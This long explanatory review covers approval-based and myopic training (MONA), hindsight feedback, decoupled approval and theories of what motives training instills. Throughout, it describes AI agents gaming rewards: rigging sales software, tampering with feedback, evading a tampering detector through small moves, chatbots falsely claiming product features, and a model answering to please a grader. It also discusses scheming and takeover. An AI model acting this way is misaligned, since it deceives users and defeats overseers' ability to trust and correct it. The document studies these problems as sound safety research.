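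Tricks matter less in mathematics than in the loan task, because a mathematical answer can be checked exactly and the worst result is usually a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Where a reward is only a rough measure of what people want, developers have more reason to use scores that don't depend on results. For example, *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning* uses rollouts but also has GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each step good, neutral or bad. This is close to the approval MONA calls for, provided the model judges the step itself and doesn't just check whether it leads to the known answer.

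Switching to judgments by people or language models need not make the scores worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that automatically generated step labels can be less reliable than such judgments, although filtering out disputed labels helps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes a way to train a process reward model without human step labels or known answers. It also notes that researchers use the term both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. A developer who wants to use MONA would need to know which kind they have.

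### Approval learned from labelled examples

Heath's trained overseer for the Camera Dropbox game used two statistical models fitted to moves from recorded episodes. Approval was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus that of the hack:

M(s,a) = P(intended behaviour) − P(hack)

A move with a 0.6 probability of intended behaviour and a 0.1 probability of the hack gets an approval of 0.5. In the March 2026 study, the best agent trained this way never used the hack, whereas ordinary training produced it in 91.5 per cent of episodes. But the agent showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent under MONA with perfect forecasts.

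The comparison is uneven because the figures for ordinary training and perfect forecasts come from the much longer original runs. The best run with learned approval lasted 1,536 steps, and its approval models learned from only 512 examples. An agent that wanders until the 50-step limit scores −0.5. The agent in the best run averaged −0.363, so it probably wandered until the limit in most episodes.

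None of the learned approvals Heath tried brought back strong reward hacking, even with a four-step planning horizon. But Heath acknowledges that the approval models may have been too weak to teach the agent much. With more training, the agents might have learned either the task or the reward hack. Heath also tested most settings only once, used only this one type of grid game, and left approval based on rollouts, by either the overseer or the agent, for later work.

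A more basic limitation is that Heath's approval models learned from examples that already identified the hack, so the formula explicitly penalizes it. A developer with such labels could penalize the hack in ordinary training. MONA is supposed to help when nobody recognizes the hack, and longer training runs with the same labels would not test that.

A more demanding test would train the approval model to predict the agent's measured score. Blocking the camera almost doubles that score, so a sufficiently accurate model would approve of moves that lead to the camera being blocked. Approval would protect the developers only as long as the model failed to predict this increase.

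## Approval given after the outcome is known

An overseer who waits for the results doesn't have to predict them. If an agent emails a supplier to ask for better terms, an overseer who rates the email at once has to guess whether the supplier will find it firm or rude, while one who waits a day can read the reply. Ngo pointed out that a speech is likewise easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and a business idea after someone has tried it. Waiting can also expose bad intentions. If an agent changes its plan sharply when the overseer starts paying closer attention, the original plan was probably manipulative, and the overseer can go back and mark it down.

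Ordinary reinforcement learning gets this benefit automatically. The overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and give another reward when the reply arrives, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. Myopic training never passes credit back, so an overseer who rates the email immediately cannot account for the reply later. In 2020 Ngo described a compromise, *semi-myopia*, in which training still reinforces each action only according to its own rating, but the overseer gives the ratings after seeing the whole trajectory (the full sequence of situations and actions).

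Semi-myopia would require few changes to existing training methods. Shah noted that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use their rewards until an attempt is over, or until they have collected a lot of experience, so an overseer could rate the actions then. The main practical limit is how long the consequences take to appear. Ngo expected many to show within minutes, as when an agent takes a wrong turn and doubles back, and he thought developers could wait a week or a month to judge an agent already at work. But the engineers in the coastal town can't wait thirty years to find out whether the salt marsh worked, so plans on that scale need a forecast under any training method.

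### The overseer takes over the credit assignment

In the company with the prototype, an overseer who rates actions in advance gives rigging the sales software a 1. If the overseer instead waits for the outcome, the agent rigs the software, which falsely reports sales of 100 one step later. The overseer still trusts the software and so rates rigging 0.9 × 100 = 90. Preparing to manufacture gets only 9, so training teaches the agent to rig.

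Ngo argued in general terms that if actions 1 to n lead to a state that fools the overseer, and the overseer rates them in hindsight, all n actions will get high ratings and training will reinforce them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would do the same with a single high reward at the end.

Approval given after the outcome is known can train an agent in exactly the same way as outcome-based rewards. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make each action more or less likely according to the discounted total of the rewards that follow it. If the overseer rates each action by that same total, as in a full replay, every update to the agent is identical. This holds even though the training program's discount factor is 0, because the overseer has already applied the discount factor γ when calculating the ratings.

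Ngo and Shah at first disagreed about whether such training is myopic. It is myopic in the sense that the training algorithm itself does no credit assignment, but not in the stricter sense that an action's effects don't influence its rating. Ngo argued that anyone who values myopic training because it stops agents from working toward wrongly rewarded states needs the stricter sense. Shah agreed that an overseer who fears manipulation over n actions shouldn't let the agent take n actions before rating them. He added that rewards often go wrong without any manipulation, as in the boat race. Ngo came to think that semi-myopia would make myopic training both more competitive and more open to manipulation.

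When the overseer rates an action after seeing what followed, MONA's causal diagram gains an arrow to the rating from each later situation the overseer looks at. The action can then affect its own rating through those situations, so MONA's theorem no longer rules out an incentive to influence them. If the overseer waits three steps, the agent can gain by controlling what the overseer sees during those steps. The length of the wait therefore limits the length of the hacks that training can reward, much as the planning horizon does in M-step myopia.

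Hindsight also gives the overseer a chance to catch the trick. The company's overseer might check the bank account, find that no money has arrived, and rate rigging 0. If the check catches rigging with probability q, rigging gets an average rating of 90 × (1 − q), which is higher than the 9 for preparing unless q is at least 0.9. The check also has to stay that reliable while training favours the attempts it misses.

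*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it can be to detect tampering. The researchers trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so an agent could change its own score by pushing the blocks. They trained a detector to estimate the probability of tampering, penalized the agent based on that estimate, and ended an episode whenever the estimate passed 50 per cent. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had never trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 78 per cent for an agent that faced no detector. In 46 per cent of all its episodes, it tampered without causing the episode to end. Both agents learned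 by ordinary reinforcement learning, but a semi-myopic agent whose overseer rates by results would have the same reason to look for gaps in the check.

### Shoppers who find out what they bought

Rating early also has a weakness, because an agent can talk the overseer into expecting good results. Liang and colleagues designed their study of AI advisers around this problem. In the shopping task, a chatbot saw the price and eight features of each of three products. A simulated customer needed one feature and relied on what the chatbot said about it. The chatbots were small language models from Meta's Llama family, and a larger Llama model played the customer and simulated what happened after the purchase.

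For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons in which the simulated customer preferred one of two conversations. In one condition, the customer judged right after the conversation and the decision. In the other, the customer first learned whether the product had the feature. The researchers then measured how much the advice had actually helped. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set was $800 scored 0.8.

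These are the results for one of the chatbots after reinforcement learning:

| When the customer judged | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers were pleased with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but it left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. For example, it would tell a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the televisions had it. The results were similar for advice about restaurants and courses.

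The last row of the table is relevant to plans whose results are decades away. A small model simulates outcomes less accurately than a large one, but its simulations still removed most of the harm. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't need the conversation as input to infer what the product is like. Its mistakes therefore don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them. The researchers acknowledge that a long process with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation than a single question about a purchase.

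The researchers also tested the chatbots on 200 people, who chose from prepared questions and read answers the models had already written. Just after deciding, the group using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction of 3.74 out of 5, and the group using the one trained on hindsight averaged 3.69. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first group's average was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first chatbot and 23 per cent for the second. People who bought nothing didn't find out whether the product would have met their requirements, so this kind of hindsight can't reveal when a chatbot talks people out of a good purchase.

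Liang and colleagues prove a result about how long an overseer needs to watch. Suppose the overseer sees N steps of the aftermath, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The overseer's estimate of how much better one policy is than another is then wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a maximum of 10 for the whole future. The limit covers only the part of the future that the overseer hasn't seen. The proof assumes that the overseer correctly judges what has already happened. That is reasonable for the shop's chatbot, whose words can't change how many pixels a television has, but less so for the company's agent, which can change the sales figure.

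Farquhar and colleagues reply to the study in their MONA paper. They point out that telling customers what they want to hear is a single-step hack, whereas their concern is that hindsight brings back multi-step hacks. As evidence, they cite the version of the loan experiment in which a frozen model's decision determined the rating and the agent went back to signalling nationality. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging difficult work.

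The two experiments are compatible because their outcomes measured different things. A chatbot can sway a simulated customer with its tone, just as the loan agent swayed the frozen model, but if the customer ends up with the wrong television, the later rating reflects that. In the loan task, the reward for a correct decision favoured using nationality, which the developers wanted to prevent, so swaying the frozen model raised the rating. Knowing the outcome can therefore correct an overseer's mistaken forecast, but it doesn't help if the measure of success is mistaken.

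### A bridge that usually holds

Hindsight can also make a reckless decision look wise. In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur, the agent, believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether the bridge will hold. An overseer who rates the decision afterwards does know. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turned out better and 0 to the other, Arthur drives across despite the 1 per cent chance of a collapse. Over 100 such bridges, the chance of at least one collapse is about 63 per cent.

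Christiano's remedies work differently when the overseer rates an action after seeing its outcome. One remedy was to give the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. An overseer who follows this rule must then give a low rating to a crossing they have just watched succeed. People find this difficult, and an overseer who does it ignores the information they waited for.

Christiano's other remedy was to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the results are, for example 0 for a safe crossing, −1 for waiting and −1,000 for a collapse. This fixes the recklessness, because driving now averages −10, which is worse than waiting. But it also turns hindsight approval into an ordinary reward for outcomes, with the same incentives.

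Rewarding outcomes also teaches an agent to avoid rare disasters only if some of them happen during training. Over 50 crossings, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the bridge never collapses. Every crossing then scores 0, and an agent learning only from these scores learns to prefer driving to waiting. An overseer who had read an inspector's report could take 10 points off every crossing in advance, even if the bridge had never collapsed.

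### Predicting a verdict that depends on the action

Christiano's original essay on Arbital includes a version of Arthur that learns entirely from ratings entered afterwards. Arthur records what he observes at each step. Hugh can enter a rating at any time for any action at any earlier step, including actions that Arthur didn't take. Arthur learns to predict these ratings and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

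Christiano compared this Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes its total future reward. AIXI would try to control whatever supplies the reward. Christiano wrote that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because he only predicts what Hugh will say about the present action. Christiano added in parentheses that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects himself to do, since Arthur's actions now affect what Hugh does later.

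That qualification becomes important when an action changes what Hugh will see. Say Hugh will rate rigging the software 90 if Arthur has rigged it, because Hugh will have seen the false figure, and 1 if Arthur hasn't. Hugh rates preparing 9 in either case. If Arthur thinks he will rig the software with probability p, the rating he expects for rigging is

90p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 89p

This is more than 9 when p is above about 0.09. Arthur will therefore prepare if he thinks he is unlikely to rig, and rig if he expects to, and either choice confirms his belief. Even when he rigs the software, he doesn't do it to change Hugh's mind, so Christiano's remark about effort is still true. But that doesn't protect the company if Arthur expects to rig.

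The result is worse if Arthur asks what Hugh would say about rigging *once Arthur had done it*. The answer is then 90, whatever Arthur expects himself to do. Training is likely to produce this version, because overseers mostly rate actions an agent has already taken. Hugh would have seen the false figure before giving almost any of the ratings of rigging in the training data. Christiano called the design promising and much better than AIXI, but said he wouldn't want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

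### Seeing one step ahead, or undoing the step

An overseer can use a little hindsight without taking on all of its risks. For example, Shah recommended that overseers of computer-using agents see the immediate result of each action. How much hindsight this involves depends on the size of a step. Shah also suggested that if an action is as small as one click, developers should let the agent take perhaps a hundred actions in each step. The overseer would then see the combined result of a hundred clicks, and the agent might be able to rig the software and open the sales report in that many. Developers who show overseers the result of each step therefore have to keep steps small enough that the results are hard to fake.

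Another commenter under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested letting the overseer reverse an action after seeing its result. If the reversal doesn't affect the rating, it limits the damage but doesn't change the agent's incentives. If the overseer also lowers the rating of every action they reverse, the agent gains by producing results that look good until the chance to reverse them has passed. Some actions, such as emailing a supplier, are also hard to undo. And the company's overseer would see sales of 100 and have no reason to reverse anything.

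### Rating an action that the agent did not take

Uesato, Ngo and colleagues proposed a different way to protect late ratings. They began with an impractical scheme in which the agent describes each action to a human and waits for a rating before acting, so that the action can't affect its own rating. Their method, *decoupled approval*, gets a similar benefit without the wait. At each step, the agent independently picks two actions using the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training reinforces only the action it asked about.

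To see how this helps, imagine that rigging the software adds 100 to the next rating that the system records, whatever that rating is about. The overseer's true ratings are 9 for preparing and 1 for rigging. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, rigging gets 101 and preparing gets 9. Under decoupled approval, an agent that chooses each action half the time gets these ratings:

| Action taken | Recorded rating of preparing | Recorded rating of rigging |
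|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 9 | 1 |
| Rig | 109 | 101 |
| Average | 59 | 51 |

The false bonus raises both averages by 50, and preparing stays ahead by 8. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for policy-gradient training. Let k be the action that the agent asks about, π(k|s) the probability that the agent chooses it, and c the false bonus. The average update is then

E[(M(s,k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[M(s,k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

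The symbol ∇log π(k|s) stands for the change to the agent that would make k more likely. The bonus depends on the action taken, which the agent chose independently of k, so it factors out of the expectation. It is then multiplied by E[∇log π(k|s)], which is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1 and training can't make every action more likely at once. On average, the agent therefore learns as though nobody had tampered with the ratings.

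In the world with the apples, the ratings came from a network that had learned the long-run value of each action from secure rewards. It made no attempt to recognize or punish tampering. The approval results below come from policy-gradient agents, and the return is the average true reward per episode:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
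| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training myopically on approval. Agents trained this way interfered with blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With agents based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Each approval figure is an average of only two training runs, though the runs differed by less than 3 percentage points.

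The proof requires the false bonus to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations because of *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise only the ratings given when the agent asks about those same actions. Rigging the sales figure is one of these when it fools the overseer, because seeing sales of 100 improves the overseer's opinion only of rigging. If the agent rigs with probability p, its questions about rigging get an average rating of 1 + 89p, the same as Arthur's prediction. Decoupling therefore protects the company only while the agent rigs less than about 9 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that some guarantee would hold if such actions were rare enough at every step, but left the proof to later work.

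Decoupled approval also makes the overseer's job harder. The agent usually hasn't taken the action it asks about, so the overseer has no results to look at and must work out what would have happened. Farquhar and colleagues liken decoupled approval to their experiment with the frozen model, but in that experiment the rating depended on a measured outcome, and the hack came back. Decoupled approval avoids this only because the overseer has to forecast again, which waiting for the outcome was supposed to make unnecessary.

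## Whether the trained agent comes to want the distant outcome

To predict this afternoon's rating, the coastal town's flood adviser has to think about the middle of the century. Ngo made the same point about any overseer whose ratings match the Q-function. An agent that learns from such ratings benefits from planning far ahead, just as an agent that learns from rewards does.

But planning for a result is different from wanting it. A bookmaker can forecast a football match in detail without caring who wins. Training acts on the adviser's proposals, which may be the same whether the adviser has come to care about the town or cares only about its ratings.

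### Three motives behind the same proposals

Suppose the adviser makes 10,000 proposals during training, and by the end the engineers rate nearly all of them highly. The adviser may want approval for its current proposal. It may want a dry town, as the engineers do. Or it may want something that merely correlated with high ratings, such as a low count of recorded floods.

A pure desire for present approval is stranger than it sounds. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems that learn like human brains might behave, illustrates it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). Under the scheme he discusses, an AI thinks in isolation and proposes one step at a time, and an auditor rates some of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine writing an email while firmly believing that the world will end when they press Send, and that their boss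 will then meet them at the gates of heaven and judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. The world doesn't end, but they believe the same about the next email. Even a lazy or corrupt employee doesn't think like this, because they know the recipient may reply and they will see their boss next week.

The motives lead to different behaviour once ratings, dry streets and flood records no longer go together:

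| Situation | Adviser that wants approval now | Adviser that wants a dry town | Adviser that wants few recorded floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers wrongly prefer a wall to the marsh | Proposes the wall | Argues for the marsh, perhaps dishonestly | Proposes whichever keeps the count lower |
| Nobody will see or rate what the adviser does | Has nothing to gain by acting | Starts buying out the lowest streets | Moves the tide gauges uphill |
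| The adviser can write binding instructions for its successor | Writes only what the engineers would approve | Orders the successor to press for the marsh | Orders the successor to leave the gauges uphill |
| The engineers truthfully offer top marks for a plan that would flood the town | Proposes the plan | Refuses | Refuses if anyone would record the flood |

The adviser that wants approval is the hardest to predict when nobody is watching. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways it might behave. It might always act as though somebody will rate it, however strong the evidence that nobody will, because any lapse during training would have lost it approval. Or it might act more on its other wishes as it becomes more confident that nobody will rate it, in which case even a slight wish could decide what it does.

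### Copying an overseer and sharing the overseer's goal

Ngo and Shah disagreed about the value of myopic training, but they agreed that it need not produce myopic thinking. Shah thought it was not particularly likely to produce such thinking in a generally intelligent system, and he didn't count that effect among its main benefits. Ngo complained that proposals for agents that think myopically usually describe a myopic training process without explaining why it is needed. He expected that developers could produce myopic thinking at least as well with ordinary training.

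Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, joined the discussion because he cared more about myopic cognition than about myopic training. He saw myopic cognition as a solution to *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well during training only to protect some other goal. He defines an agent's thinking as myopic if its goal concerns what it outputs and not what that output causes.

Hubinger thought an agent could do well at long-range tasks by imitating its overseer. When an overseer gives approval, they read the agent's answer and judge how well it will work. Under imitation, the overseer writes their own answer, and a program measures how far the agent's answer is from it. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own answer, but they never judge those of the agent's.

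Imitating the overseer changes Ngo's example of the novel, in which the overseer is swayed by propaganda they have to predict. With imitation, the overseer just writes the next paragraph, and any propaganda they would not have written makes the agent's paragraph less like theirs. Ngo accepted this as reasonable, although he didn't expect imitation to compete with other training methods.

Demski saw no significant difference between Q-learning and myopic imitation of a Q-learner, and doubted that Hubinger's distinction was useful for classifying training. Hubinger agreed that the two training setups could be the same but said the resulting agents might still differ internally. An agent that copies a Q-learner will pick up any odd habit it has, while an agent that pursues the same reward directly will not. Shah replied that he, Ngo and Demski all thought an agent that internally just copied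 its overseer would be safer, but doubted that myopic training would produce one. Another participant asked what in the training would favour an agent that tries to do what the overseer would do over one that pursues the overseer's goal.

The odd habits Hubinger describes suggest part of an answer. Suppose the engineers overrate walls out of professional habit, and this changes their verdict on 1 proposal in 100. An adviser that wants approval learns to propose a wall in those cases. An adviser that wants a dry town proposes the marsh and gets a lower rating, so training weakens its motive slightly. Training can therefore distinguish the two advisers in the cases where the engineers are mistaken. Better forecasts would make the adviser more useful, but they would also make such cases rarer. If the forecasts were perfect, so that approval ranked every action by its results, there would be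 no such cases.

Even the mistakes don't help us tell what the adviser wants if it understands its situation. An adviser that wants a dry town may propose the wall anyway, to keep its good ratings and its influence until it can act freely. Researchers call this *scheming*, and a schemer's proposals during training can be identical to those of an adviser that wants only approval.

### "People approve of whatever maximizes utility"

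Yudkowsky worries that, in cases training never covers, a system might predict approval for whatever maximizes expected utility. Christiano writes on Arbital that the system would fill in its own version of utility, of how people weigh evidence, and of how they compare possible choices. A mistake in any of these could lead it to do something irreversible.

For example, the flood adviser might come to estimate approval by counting how many homes a plan would save from flooding. This estimate would closely match the engineers' ratings of ordinary proposals. But a plan to demolish every home in the town would leave no homes to flood, so the adviser would rank it first.

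Christiano expected a capable predictor to notice such a mistake, though he left open how much of its apparent absurdity is due to humans predicting other humans. His reply is stronger now because language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can easily predict that residents would object to the demolition.

However, Yudkowsky's objection is still serious as a claim about motives. An adviser that has come to want as few flooded homes as possible could predict the residents' objections perfectly and still treat them as an obstacle.

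### Approval for the agent's own thinking

Christiano saw a related problem in his own design. Arthur, the agent, has to predict what Hugh, the overseer, will say, and he might pursue goals to do so. For instance, he might run a calculation because it will improve the prediction, then look for more computing power to improve it further. Arthur would then have an internal goal even though he seemed only to follow approval.

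Christiano's remedy, set out on Arbital, is to let approval govern the agent's internal decisions as well. Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly. Christiano also expected this to stop the agent from searching for actions that Hugh doesn't understand and would mistakenly rate highly. An agent that tries to maximize its ratings may run such a search, but Hugh wouldn't approve of it, so an agent whose internal decisions depend on his approval wouldn't run it.

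An agent can't apply the rule to every operation, since checking what Hugh would approve itself takes many small operations. Christiano answered that goal-directed programs have the same limitation. They move a number from one place to another because that is the next instruction, and only the programmer had a purpose in mind. An approval-directed agent could likewise rely on simple rules, as long as somebody chose them because they lead to approved behaviour. Christiano gave an example from his own programming, a function that picks one of two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a small model to predict his choice.

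Christiano admitted that data would be a problem, because there is far more information about what leads to what than about which mental steps people approve of. He also warned that the remedy would fail if developers found their agents by *black-box search*, testing many candidates and keeping those that behave well. Agents that earned the most approval in the tests would not necessarily seek it elsewhere, "any more than humans are reliable reproductive-fitness-maximizers". He thought it unlikely that anyone would build whole agents this way, but more likely that they would build components this way.

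Training a modern language model is closer to black-box search than to the design Christiano preferred. Developers adjust billions of parameters according to how well the model's outputs score, and they understand only part of the resulting model. They can rate the reasoning that a model writes down, and Ngo explicitly counted an agent's thoughts as part of the action that an overseer could rate. But the model may do some of its thinking without writing it down, and an overseer who rates only written reasoning would not see it.

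### How a forecast could become a wish

Byrnes agrees that auditing each step in advance removes one danger. Without audits, an agent might make a small grab for money or influence, score better because of it, and become bolder as training reinforces the habit. But he doubts that auditing prevents the agent from acquiring long-term desires as a by-product of learning to predict the auditor.

Byrnes starts from the fact that auditors are often right. The auditor's opinion of a plan depends on where they think it will lead, so an agent has to form its own expectations about the future to predict that opinion. When the agent expects a plan to turn out well, the auditor usually rates it highly. The learning algorithm may then attach value to good results themselves, since they predict high ratings. Byrnes thinks the algorithms he has in mind work by "finders keepers": if several values explain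 the past ratings equally well, the one the algorithm finds first tends to stay.

Byrnes concedes that training would correct the agent whenever it gave up approval now for a result later, but says that such conflicts are rare in ordinary circumstances. Suppose the adviser's wish for approval and its wish for a dry town lead to different proposals in 1 case in 1,000. In the other 999, the wish for a dry town helps the adviser write proposals that the engineers like, so training strengthens that wish. If the exceptional case is the one in which the adviser can seize the town's budget, it will receive the bad rating only after it has taken the money.

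The training also builds the skills an agent would need in that exceptional case. If the adviser can think for hours before each proposal, it gets better ratings by setting subgoals, inventing new strategies and working out how the auditors will react. It could use the same skills to make a proposal the first move in a longer plan of its own.

Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn a model of the world and pursue goals within it, much as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he warns that his conclusions may not hold for language models. He also allows that rewarding outcomes directly might be even worse. He describes a plausible way the adviser could come to care about the town, but he doesn't establish how often this would happen or how much the adviser would care.

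In July 2025 Byrnes made a broader argument about rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its effects. An overseer who tries to punish lying can punish only the lies they detect. If they detect 95 lies out of 100, the rule "don't lie" wrongly predicts punishment for the other five, while "don't lie when they can catch you" fits all 100. Byrnes didn't expect agents to prefer the honest rule for its simplicity, because a game-playing program can learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in *Pac-Man* except when they turn blue. He also thought setting traps for the agent would teach it to recognize traps. A prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to get out, and will if a riot leaves the gates open.

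Byrnes concluded that almost all rewards now in use would eventually produce schemers. Shah objected that training reinforces only what an agent did during a limited period before the reward, so sneaky behaviour should appeal to the agent only if it pays off within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that in a brain-like system the length of that period does not limit how far ahead the agent plans, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who already had a thirty-year career plan.

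They disagreed less about MONA. Byrnes rejected it mainly because he thought it would make agents too weak to be useful. He also worried that a method designed to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. Shah agreed that it might, but thought this justified saying "this might happen" and not "this is doomed". Byrnes accepted the correction and moved the point to a footnote.

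### Motives that training never rewarded

A language model also has habits from before it was trained as an agent. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a *persona selection model*, in which a language model can be seen as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves.

MONA's coding agents kept writing varied tests even though variety wasn't rewarded, which is probably a benign example of a model bringing an existing inclination into training. A model inclined to cheat could bring that inclination into MONA training in the same way. Ratings would weaken it wherever the overseer marked down a dishonest step, but the model might still cheat in situations that never came up in training. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues claim only that they can prevent unintended behaviour "in particular cases and ways".

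*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, offers a general way to think about which motives survive training. Its central idea is that a motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. For each possible motive, one asks what an agent with that motive would do, then whether those actions would increase the motive's influence.

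Under ordinary reinforcement learning, several kinds of agent can do as well as possible by this standard. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something very close to it, for its own sake. Schemers want something beyond training and seek reward as a means to it. Other agents have a patchwork of motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour, such as a wish to pass tests when writing programs and a habit of politeness in conversation. An adviser that wants approval now is a fitness-seeker, and one that wants few recorded floods might be partway to having such a patchwork.

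An adviser that wants a dry town fits none of these descriptions neatly. Mallen discusses a similar case in which developers want an AI to advance AI research over many years. They can't measure that result in time to train on it, so they rate each action by how much progress it seems to make. An AI that came to want long-term progress would do well in training because the developers designed the ratings to track progress, even though neither progress nor the wish for it causes the ratings. By the same reasoning, the better the engineers' ratings track the town's future, the more training favours an adviser that cares about that future.

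In Mallen's model, rating actions in advance means that training gives less support to motives that aim at actual outcomes, provided those outcomes no longer affect the ratings. But a schemer does equally well whether the engineers rate forecasts or results, because it gives them whatever they reward.

Many possible long-term goals would give an agent a reason to scheme, and there are far fewer ways to want approval for its own sake, so schemers seem likelier. But a schemer has to keep working out that approval serves its real goal. If that extra reasoning never changes what the agent does during training, it may fade and leave an agent that simply wants approval. Neither consideration comes with a measurement of its strength.

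### What MONA selects for

*Fitness-Seekers* applies this reasoning to MONA. In ordinary training of language models, an agent often receives one reward at the end of a task, and every action gets the same credit. An agent that wants the highest reward for the whole task then behaves exactly like one that wants the strongest reinforcement for its current action. MONA gives each action its own rating, so the two agents behave differently.

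At the company with the prototype, an agent that wants the highest total rigs the sales software. Under MONA, the overseer rates rigging below preparing, so training weakens that agent's motive. An agent that wants reinforcement for its present action prepares, and training strengthens that motive. Mallen stresses that MONA favours such an agent but does not guarantee one, since a mix of other motives could produce the same actions.

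Mallen thinks an agent that cares only about its present action might be safer, because taking over the world with a single action would be nearly impossible. A takeover would require many coordinated actions, and at each step the agent would have to trust its later self to reward what it did. But he takes little comfort from this difficulty. Once the agent controlled its own rewards, it could reward the earlier actions while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to return favours might be enough.

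The motive may also change after training. Mallen expects that an agent that thinks about its own values for long enough could drift toward long-term goals. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to preserve it, which an agent that wants immediate approval mostly lacks. "Approval" may also stop meaning much to an agent that can control the whole rating process. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen calls the effect of such reflection the most important thing his model leaves out.

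Ngo considered a narrower version of this possibility in 2020. After learning about evolution, some people began to justify behaviour on the grounds that it increases reproductive fitness, and an agent that learned about its own training might make a similar mistake. Ngo thought this was unlikely to matter much, because an agent clever enough to understand its training would already have most of its goals. He called the whole line of thought very speculative.

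### Testing what a model wants

One possible test is the truthful offer in the last row of the table of motives, which Mallen calls an *honest test*. Developers credibly promise an agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. An agent that wants only present reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards.

A refusal is harder to interpret. An agent that shares the developers' aims will refuse, but so may a schemer that wants to keep its position, or an agent that doesn't believe the offer. Training an agent to refuse may teach it to distrust such offers or to hide its motives better. Honest tests can therefore expose some agents that want approval, but they can't show that the others share their overseers' aims.

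Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that changed what a model believed about its grader. A model pursuing the grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the experiment had to make the grader and the developer disagree.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But models can distrust claims in a prompt, so the researchers wanted a more reliable way to change what models believe.

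They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the Python programming language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

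grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70 per cent of cases and the second in 20 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* explains that the conflict is necessary because documents describing only the grader's taste might lead a model to infer that users liked comprehensions too, and to start writing them for that reason.

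The researchers applied this method to several versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed comparatively small. Training had made the model more responsive to what it thought graders wanted, rather than to authorities in general.

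The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

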